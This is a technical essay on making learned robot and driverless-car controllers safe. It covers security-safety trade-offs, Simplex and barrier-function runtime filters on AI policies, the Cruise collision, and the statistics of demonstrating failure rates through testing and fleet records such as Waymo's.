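According to Leveson and Thomas, a rental company's anti-theft device once stranded cars on ferries in Washington state. The device was designed to disable any car that moved while its engine was off, and it did so when the ferries carried parked rental cars. Nobody could drive off until tow trucks arrived. In a warehouse or plant, a similar clash between a security measure and normal operation could injure someone, and a few kinds of clash recur.

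Installing security patches quickly can conflict with safety re-approval. When someone publishes a flaw in a robot's radio software, the security team wants to install the patch immediately, and the manufacturer may have a legal duty to supply it. The safety team wants to repeat its tests first, because a patch that delays the stop by 50 milliseconds adds 7.5 centimetres of travel at 1.5 metres per second. Engineers can avoid much of the conflict by running network software and safety software on separate computers, so that a patch to one does not invalidate the evidence for the other. When a patch does affect a safety function, the operator can park the robot until the tests are complete, or disconnect it from the network during that time to remove the attacker's route without changing any code.

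Access locks can conflict with emergency access. Security staff want passwords and a lockout after several wrong attempts, but a supervisor can't be expected to remember her password while a robot has a packer pinned against a shelf. The usual solution is to leave actions that make the robot safer unlocked and put strong locks on the rest. Anyone can press the emergency stop or pull a mechanical brake release, but restarting the robot or changing its protective zone takes a login and a key. This is harder to apply when an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, releasing the arm's brakes could free the packer or drop a box on her.

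Encryption can delay a robot's safety stop. With a protective zone of 0.8 metres and a stopping distance of 0.56 metres on a dry floor, the robot has 0.24 metres to spare, which it covers in about 160 milliseconds. Sensing, computing, sending the message and engaging the brakes all have to fit into that time. A modern controller can check a short message in far less, but setting up a new encrypted connection after a dropout can take all of it. A stop command isn't secret, so engineers can authenticate it without encrypting it, and keep the connection open. They can also make the brakes engage whenever expected messages stop arriving, or wire the scanner directly to the brakes, which leaves no message to protect. They then include any remaining delay when calculating the protective distance.

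Stopping a robot whenever its sensors disagree makes it safer, but an attacker who learns to cause such disagreement can exploit this rule. With a cheap laser, an attacker could halt a warehouse all day. Besides the lost production, repeated unexplained stops may lead a supervisor under pressure to shrink the protective zone or switch off the cross-check, which would make the robot less safe.

Engineers can set different responses for different sensor readings. If the scanner detects something inside the zone, the robot always stops. If two sensors disagree about a distant object, the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second, a speed from which it can stop in just over 2 centimetres. The system should also log every stop and alert security staff when stops cluster with nobody nearby. An attacker can still slow the robot, but the warehouse has to accept this because if the robot ignored repeated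 alarms, an attacker could make it hit someone.

### One analysis or two

Engineers disagree about whether one team should analyse both safety and security. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on applying the functional safety standard IEC 61508 together with IEC 62443. The two standards remain separate, each with its own specialists, and the main task is to manage the interface between them. IEC TR 63074 (2019) gives similar guidance for machines, covering threats that could stop a safety-related control system from keeping a machine safe.

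Analysing safety and security separately has practical advantages. Few people can both calculate a brake's failure rate and find a vulnerability in a radio protocol. A robot's hazards stay much the same for years, but a new attack can appear any week, and a joint file would need reopening each time. A safety file also circulates among auditors, suppliers and customers, who don't need to know the robot's security weaknesses.

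Separate safety and security analyses work together only if the two teams exchange precise statements. The safety team should give the security team a list of safety functions, with the harm that would follow if an intruder altered each one. The security team should respond with testable commitments, such as "no device outside the safety zone can change the scanner's settings". If the safety file only assumes "a secure network", each team can believe that the other has dealt with a threat such as a connected laptop.

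Leveson (2020) argues for a single inclusive definition of safety and security, and for integrated methods. A packer can suffer the same injury whether a typing error or an intruder shrank a robot's safety zone, and a designer can guard against both by making the zone hard to change without a check. Analysing safety and security together also reveals conflicts while the design is still on paper. Two teams that work separately may discover only at installation that one has put a password on the stop button the other relied on.

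Joint analysis can also have gaps. The security extension of STPA began from safety losses. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes a successor, STPA-SafeSec, designed partly because the original did not consider security problems unrelated to safety. Analysts can reduce this gap by listing "leak of camera recordings" as a loss, which the handbook allows. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) notes that security is considered only during the search for causes, after the safety risk analysis, and asks whether the approach could be improved.

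Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach* rejects fully disconnected work as inefficient but finds it less obvious whether to merge the methods or link them. For the warehouse robot, a mixture seems best. Both teams should draw the control structure and list the unsafe control actions together, since the dirty scanner, the missed worker and the altered zone all lead to the same failure to stop. The safety engineers can then test windows and brakes while the security engineers try to break into the laptop. When their requirements conflict, one named person needs the authority to decide, and should record the reason so that nobody later mistakes the unlocked emergency stop for a fault and locks it.

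## Limiting what the AI can do while it runs

Requiring the robot to stop for any solid object in its path protects people only if something enforces the requirement while the learned policy is driving. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors and blocks or changes any that would lead to a hazard. As with the conventional scanner, engineers then verify the monitor rather than the policy.

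The same arrangement can guard against a human's mistakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio for the third time, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

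That system did not depend on who or what was flying, which makes the approach attractive for AI. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the monitor does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. A warehouse could therefore install a retrained policy without verifying the stopping function again. The researchers add that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

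### A simple controller behind a complex one

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, such as a learned policy, proposes commands, and a decision module checks them. If a command fails the check, a baseline controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify takes over.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a fast program sometimes makes mistakes and a slow one is proven correct. A computer can run the fast one, check that its output is sorted, and use the slow one if it isn't. There is no such quick test for the correctness of a robot's movement, but a monitor can check whether the baseline controller could still recover after the movement, which is enough for safety.

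His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which engineers had known for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

The decision module's rule can be written as follows:

let command u pass only if f(x, u, w) is in R for every disturbance w.

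Here x is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and f predicts the state one control period later. The disturbances w include slippery patches of floor. R is the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe.

Suppose the warehouse robot now has stronger brakes, which slow it at 3 metres per second squared and stop it from full speed in 0.5 seconds, over 37.5 centimetres. The robot travels another 15 centimetres in the 0.1 seconds between the monitor's checks, so the baseline controller must start braking when a shelf is less than 52.5 centimetres ahead. At 45 centimetres the robot could still stop, but if the monitor let one more command through, only 30 centimetres would remain and the robot would hit the shelf at about 0.7 metres per second.

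Engineers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the baseline controller, once it takes over, keeps control forever, and that there had been little work on switching back. In a warehouse, that design would leave every robot parked after its first close approach. But if the policy regains control as soon as its commands pass the safety check, the robot may jerk between driving and braking. Engineers can avoid this by requiring extra clearance, say 80 centimetres, before the policy drives again.

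Simplex protects people only if the policy can't interfere with the other two parts. Those two parts need their own processor and memory, and enough computing time to act before the robot leaves R.

### Checking each plan instead of the controller

A baseline controller that only brakes is fairly easy to verify. It is much harder to prove that a controller can always steer fifteen aircraft around one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at every step, so that neither controller needs verification in advance:

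1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a complete plan that ends safely, such as "drive on for 0.1 seconds, then brake and stay still".
3. The decision module predicts where the plan would lead, allowing for disturbances.
4. If every predicted state is safe, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, it carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

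The system always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one in storage and the module replaces a stored plan only with another safe one. This holds even if both controllers produce nonsense. The proof requires an accurate model of the system and an end state where the system can remain safely for as long as necessary.

A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the AI keeps full control as long as its commands always leave a safe way out and the other two parts find it. In their simulation of fifteen F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks flying without the checks caused a collision. With the checks, the same kind of imperfect networks brought all the aircraft across at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout.

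### Limiting speed with a barrier function

Simplex either accepts a command or rejects it. A safety filter can instead change a command by just enough to make it safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h(x) that engineers define so that it is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter has to keep h(x) ≥ 0, and it does so by requiring

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the robot always uses the full allowance, h shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never gets there. Any command that meets the condition keeps h at least as high as this.

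Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 1 metre from a packer who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them, so h = d − 1 metre, and let α be 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ d − 1, with v in metres per second and d in metres. At 2 metres the robot may approach at 1 metre per second, at 1.5 metres it may approach at 0.5 metres per second, and at 1 metre it must stop.

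The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the AI's:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the policy's command would move the robot's gripper towards the packer at 1.4 metres per second and upwards at 0.4, the filter in this example reduces the approach speed to 1.0 and leaves the upward speed alone. If the command already meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

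The choice of α depends on the brakes. A robot that follows the limit must decelerate at α times its speed. With α = 1 per second, this is at most 1.5 metres per second squared, half of what the stronger brakes can deliver. With α = 10 per second, it would be 15, so the filter would let the robot drive at full speed until it was too late to stop. The formula would still look correct because it assumes that the robot can reach any speed the filter sets.

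The limit also changes when people move. If the packer at 2 metres walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the limit becomes v ≤ 1 − 1.6, or −0.6 metres per second, so the robot has to back away. If a shelf blocks its way, no permitted command exists. Engineers need to plan for this case, either with a fallback or by keeping the robot further away from the start.

### How much distance a moving person needs

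ISO's technical specification for robots that work near people, ISO/TS 15066, contains a formula for this distance. In simplified form it is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C.

S is the protective distance at which the robot must start to react. The person walks at v_h during both the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s. The robot keeps moving at v_r during the reaction time and then travels the braking distance B. The allowance C covers errors in the measured positions and how far an arm can reach into the zone before a sensor detects it.

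The table uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a robot speed of 1.5. Its last column shows the effect of a stop message that arrives 0.3 seconds late.

| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking until the robot has stopped | 0.96 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot driving on before it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Braking distance | 0.375 m | 0.375 m |
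| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **about 1.69 m** | **about 2.62 m** |

The delay adds 0.93 metres to the zone, because the person and the robot approach each other at 3.1 metres per second. If the aisle has no room for a larger zone, the robot has to slow down. To keep the 1.69-metre zone despite the late message, it could drive at no more than about 0.8 metres per second, roughly half its full speed.

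A protective zone of 0.8 metres may be enough for a packer who stands still but not for one who walks towards the robot. But with a larger zone, the robot will stop for nearly everyone who shares an aisle with it. Many operators would prefer an outer zone where the robot slows down and an inner zone where it stops.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

A safety filter needs the policy's command but not its internal workings, so engineers can add one to a finished vision-language-action model. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the one object in the scene that the arm is most likely to hit. A detector and depth cameras locate that object, and the software encloses it and the robot's hand in ellipsoids. The barrier function h measures the gap between the ellipsoids.

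Two filters from September 2026 protect more of the arm. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) places five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the hazard as it moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of everything the sensors detect and computes a barrier function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. This filter covers the whole arm and anything the arm is holding.

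All three used versions of the policy π0.5. The table compares it with and without each filter.

| Test | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation, still obstacles | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation, still obstacles | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation, mostly moving obstacles | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
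| Agarwal, real arm | 5 of 16 → 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 |

The teams counted collisions by different rules, so the rows cannot be used to rank the filters. Agarwal counted a simulated run as a collision if the obstacle moved more than a millimetre. Many of these collisions would hurt nobody. When he counted only runs in which the robot touched the obstacle, the collision rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

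On the real arm, the difference between 11 runs with contact and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but someone moved the obstacle by hand, so conditions varied between runs. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm put a banana in a bowl twice, and the barrier value stayed positive throughout. The filter can therefore work at full speed on real hardware, but one continuous trial is not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

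A filter can be fast enough to make up for a slow policy. In Agarwal's system, π0.5 takes 177 milliseconds to compute a chunk of ten movements, while the barrier calculation takes about 2 milliseconds per movement. The filter can therefore adjust the last movements in the chunk using measurements taken after the policy's images.

Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS under their own rules and found that it had about three times as many collisions as their filter but completed more tasks. The share of runs that succeeded without a collision was similar, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for their filter. Some runs with their filter failed when the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch.

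Hu and colleagues describe a related problem in which the safety filter itself causes a distribution shift. The filter may push the arm somewhere that rarely appeared in the training data, such as high above the table, and the policy may then behave erratically. The robot can get stuck as a result, even though it remains safe.

Collision avoidance also varies widely between scenes, which an average does not show. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for eight scenes from one group of tasks. AEGIS avoided collisions in every run for two scenes but in only 32% of runs for another. The paper's own method avoided them in 46% to 100% of runs, depending on the scene. An operator would need to know which of these scenes its shelves resemble.

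Even with the best of these filters, about one in eleven simulated runs had a collision, which is far too many for a safety function. Such a filter could reduce how often the warehouse robot's conventional scanner has to intervene, but it could not replace the scanner.

### Wrong measurements

A barrier function guarantees only that the *measured* h stays positive, so a filter that works as designed can still let the robot reach a person if the sensor is wrong. Suppose a sensor places the packer 1 metre too far away. When she is 2 metres from the robot, the filter computes h = 3 − 1 and sets the speed limit at 2 metres per second instead of 1. The robot's top speed is 1.5, so the filter does not slow it. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, but it reaches zero only when the sensor reads 1 metre, and by then the robot is touching her.

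Engineers can subtract the sensor's largest expected error from its reading. If readings may be 10 centimetres too long, they use h = d − 0.1 − 1. This protects the packer from ordinary inaccuracy, but not if the sensor is misaligned, a trolley blocks its view, or an attacker sends false echoes.

Perception failed in several ways in the simulated tests. Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception errors: the vision-language model named the wrong obstacle, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the software cut off part of its shape. In 6 of 624 runs of one of Agarwal's tests, the system chose a plausible but wrong description and guarded the wrong object. Wilkinson and colleagues found that their collision-free rate dropped from 91.2% to 76.7% if the filter ignored the object in the gripper. When a robot carries boxes past people's heads, preventing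 collisions with the box is at least as important as preventing collisions with the arm.

Better measurements would prevent only some collisions. In a test with an obstacle that moved 30 centimetres, the arm collided in 22.4% of runs with Agarwal's filter, and in 18.4% when he gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movement. His proof assumes a fixed obstacle, continuous control and exact knowledge of how the arm moves. In practice, the filter updates in steps, approximates the arm's movement and does not protect the elbow.

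Agarwal's implementation also has a gap that matters more than its average performance. When no command satisfies the barrier condition, it logs the event and carries out the AI's unfiltered command. If a packer walked towards a robot with a shelf behind it, the filter would stop protecting her when she needed it. Agarwal acknowledges that the system has no certified fallback and treats its lower collision rate as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

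A monitor is also weaker if it depends on the policy it monitors. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that works out what to avoid from the policy's own attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence the policy's output. This saves computing time, but if a printed patch or an odd shadow misleads the policy, it may mislead the filter too. A depth sensor that the policy does not use would be a better check.

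### Hazards that are not distances

Barrier functions work well when engineers can express the danger as a distance, a speed or a force. Rules such as "don't spill the bag" or "don't hand someone a knife blade first" are harder to write as formulas. A robot may keep every required distance and still do harm by breaking one of these rules.

Researchers have tried learning the barrier from data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a test with a real robot arm whose unfiltered policy always lifted a bag and spilled its contents. To estimate how close the robot was to a spill, the researchers used a world model, a learned component that predicts what the robot's cameras will record after each possible movement. A filter that switched abruptly between allowing and overriding the policy barely let the arm lift the bag or slide it along the table. The researchers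 designed their barrier to intervene more gradually.

Another filter follows a rule given in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that in block-stacking experiments the filter usually guided the robot arm to the block named in the rule, but that the arm completed the whole stack much less often. In other tests, the filter treated a forbidden object differently from a harmless one, so it was not just avoiding every object.

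These filters can address hazards that a laser scanner can't detect, but they lose much of the appeal of runtime assurance because the monitor is itself a learned component. It can encounter unfamiliar situations, and engineers have to justify its decisions with tests instead of a short proof. For the warehouse robot, a gripper that can't pick up knives or a rule that keeps open containers out of its orders may be easier to justify.

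### When stopping is dangerous

Simplex, barrier functions and the protective-distance formula all work best when a system can stop and stay stopped. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists robots for which an immediate stop may be unsafe, including those that are balancing, carrying a person, or holding something hot or fragile. Depending on the situation, a safer response might be to retreat slowly, put the object down or hold still with less force.

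A humanoid robot shows how difficult this can be. When a wheeled robot loses power, its brakes can hold it in place, but a humanoid that loses power while standing falls over. Freezing its joints in mid-stride has much the same result. In a simple model of walking, the robot can come to rest only if it places a foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

v√(z/g),

where v is its forward speed, z the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor, the foot has to land about 27 centimetres ahead. To stop, the robot must first take another step, and the floor there must be clear.

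A hard-wired emergency stop, which cuts the motors' power, works well on other machines, but on a humanoid it may drop 40 kilograms of machinery onto the person who pressed the button. A controlled crouch would be safer, but it needs power, working joints and accurate balance sensors, and one of those may have failed and triggered the fallback.

Keeping people at a distance is the most dependable protection left. A robot 1.3 metres tall can fall on someone 1.3 metres away, so engineers would have to add at least that much to the protective distance. With the speeds and times in the earlier example, the distance would grow from 1.69 metres to about 3 metres, which rules out people working side by side with the robot.

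### The Cruise collision

A fallback can also cause harm when the system chooses the wrong one. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a car with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman was crossing against the signal, and the human-driven car hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard but hit and ran over her before stopping.

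It then started moving again to pull over to the side of the road, and dragged the woman underneath it about 6 metres at up to roughly 12 kilometres per hour. Firefighters had to free her. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

The taxi's software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the car's side. After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's lawyers hired the consultancy Exponent to investigate, and its engineers found that a side camera had captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them as part of a person or track them.

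In Simplex terms, the taxi was right to abandon normal driving, but its baseline behaviour was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the system did not check this before the car moved. It also chose that behaviour using the same perception that had just lost track of the woman, and the violent impact had made its picture of the scene less reliable.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

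Staying put requires less information about the scene than pulling over does, and it gives people time to look. It can also be the wrong choice, since a stationary car can pin someone or block an ambulance. A similar rule for the warehouse robot would keep its wheels braked and its arm still after any unexpected contact until someone has checked around and beneath it. The manual brake release would stay within reach in case a packer is trapped.

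## What testing and operating records can prove

Suppose the warehouse robot, with its scanner and fallback in place, works for a year and hurts nobody. How much that year proves about its safety depends on how dangerous the robot could be and still, by luck, hurt nobody in that time.

### The 3/n bound

Let λ be the number of dangerous failures per hour, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of running n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). Engineers usually rule out any λ that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value at which

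e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

One robot running non-stop for a year collects 8,760 operating hours. If it has no failures in that time, the record rules out only failure rates above about three a year.

To support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, the robot would need to run for 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. That is about 3,400 years for one robot, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 1,000. A single failure during the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n and lengthen the test by more than half.

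Some operating hours provide better evidence than others. If the stopping function breaks, nobody notices until someone steps in front of the robot, so a night in an empty warehouse adds to n but gives the owner almost no evidence about whether the function works.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same calculation to driverless cars in 2016. American traffic kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need more than twelve years to drive that far, and would have to do so without a death. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95% confidence" here means that a car with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability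 that the car is safe enough.

### Rates too low to test

Aircraft need much lower failure rates than the warehouse robot. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

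They then examined the usual ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they studied, the chance of failing on a single input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Another is to run several independently written versions and combine their outputs by voting. The calculation then needs proof that the versions fail independently, which no experiment can provide at these rates.

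Faster testing helps only when a system rarely has to act. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is

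t₀/(t₀ + t).

A robot that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million. A good development process doesn't provide enough evidence either. If a company's last ten products all met their target, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own, which is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in ten million hours.

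Repairs complicate the record too, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time afterwards and seeing no failure from it.

Neither paper denies that very reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year for a long time. But people learned this from the switches in service, and the owner of a dangerous machine wants to know how reliable it is before it goes into service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability.

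The argument that testing cannot demonstrate a low enough failure rate is strongest when there are few machines and the permitted rate is extremely low. A fleet of 1,000 robots can run enough hours within a few years to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. But packers would be working beside the robots throughout the test, before that rate had been demonstrated.

### Adding what engineers already know

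Before testing begins, engineers already know how similar robots have behaved, and they may have proofs about parts of the software. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the test record, but it normally requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could justify such detailed estimates.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of the assessor's beliefs, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". The method then uses whichever detailed belief fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic answer.

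Suppose the owner wants to show a rate of at most p, and the assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that the robot meets a stricter rate ε. For a record without failures, the most pessimistic belief puts every good robot exactly at ε and every bad one just above p, where it is hardest to catch. After n clean hours, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

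With p = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁸ per hour, the running time needed for 95% confidence is as follows.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean hours needed | Time for a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 3.7 years |
| 80% | 17 million | 2 years |
| 90% | 8 million | 11 months |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor whose prior confidence θ is 50% gains nothing over the 3/n bound, and one who starts at 95% needs no test at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could bring the mileage for driverless cars down to a feasible level. That is true, but the argument then depends mostly on justifying θ, and Littlewood and Strigini had warned that such strong beliefs need a scientific foundation. A prior of 90% may be defensible for a safety scanner with decades of field data, but it would be hard to justify for a newly trained policy.

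The formula also assumes that each hour is an independent trial, but a robot that drives the same aisle all day keeps meeting the same few situations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for doubt about independence and finds that some failures in the record can let confidence grow closer to certainty. Failures scattered among successes suggest that the trials vary, which makes the successes less likely to be a lucky streak.

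A newer use of the method is to control how fast a fleet grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes schemes in which a company deploys in stages and uses safe operation in each stage to refine a cautious forecast for the next. For example, ten robots might work for three months before forty more join them. If the forecast is wrong, fewer people are exposed to the risk before the company finds out than if all fifty robots had started at once.

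### Scenarios, simulation and rare events

Instead of waiting for a dangerous situation, engineers can stage it. A scenario test estimates the chance of failure *given* that the situation occurs, and the contribution to the overall rate is

(how often the situation occurs) × (chance of failure when it does).

Suppose a worker crouches at a bottom shelf and leans into the robot's path once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the robot fails to stop in fewer than one such case in 1,000, this hazard adds less than 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 stops in front of a crouching dummy without a failure would support that failure rate, and a test team could run them in weeks. The estimate is only sound if somebody has observed how often workers lean into the path and if the tests cover the different ways real workers crouch. Adding up such estimates for all known hazards still leaves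 out any situation that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is.

Simulation lets engineers vary the situation thousands of times, but random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. In importance sampling, one kind of rare-event sampling, engineers make dangerous situations more common and then correct for having done so. Say a worker steps out less than half a metre ahead in one of every 10,000 encounters. The engineers make this happen in every second simulated encounter, so each collision that results counts as only 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a collision. If 10,000 encounters produce 50 collisions, all of this type, the estimate is

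50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

Ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce one accident. Another technique, splitting, divides the path to an accident into steps. The engineers estimate how often the robot comes within a metre of someone, restart many runs from those moments to estimate how often it gets within half a metre, and so on, then multiply the results. Both techniques can miss a kind of failure that the engineers did not direct the simulation towards, and the calculated margin of error will not account for it.

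They also estimate the collision rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the warehouse. To measure the gap, a team can run the same encounters in both and compare stopping distances, detections and contacts. If real stops are 5 centimetres longer on average, the team can correct for that. Rare events are harder to check. Even if the simulated and real results match in all 300 pairs on whether the robot touched the dummy, by the 3/n bound they could still differ in up to 1% of encounters, which is ten thousand times the estimated collision rate of 10⁻⁶. The case for trusting that estimate therefore depends on how well the engineers understand the physics and the sensors.

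Unlike simulations, physical tests are limited by the number of scenarios, the exposure and the duration, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes. Driverless-car companies use both simulation and physical tests. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted simulated collisions alongside real ones over 6.1 million miles with trained operators. That mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which are frequent, but detecting differences in severe collisions takes many more miles.

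Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. According to *Safety Impact*, Waymo's public data page, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study includes only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal kinds of accidents that only software would cause, such as the Cruise dragging.

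### The driverless-car record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest public record of a learned system moving among people without a driver. Its data page lists 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area.

The most useful outside analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore sorted 977 incidents by hand, judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. That left 64 crashes involving Waymo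 cars driving themselves without a human driver aboard.

| Analysis | Miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower | about 85 to 99% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% lower | about 79 to 85% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% lower | 60 to 75% lower |
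| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with injury | 81% lower | 68 to 89% lower |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are calculated from its published percentages and differences, which imply about 3 serious crashes and 183 crashes with any injury. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the comparison found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people in recent cars with modern driver assistance. The advantage has also lasted, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Waymo researchers in which injury crashes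 were already 80% lower after 7.1 million miles.

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo gives these figures for crashes with any reported injury.

| Crash type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
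| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

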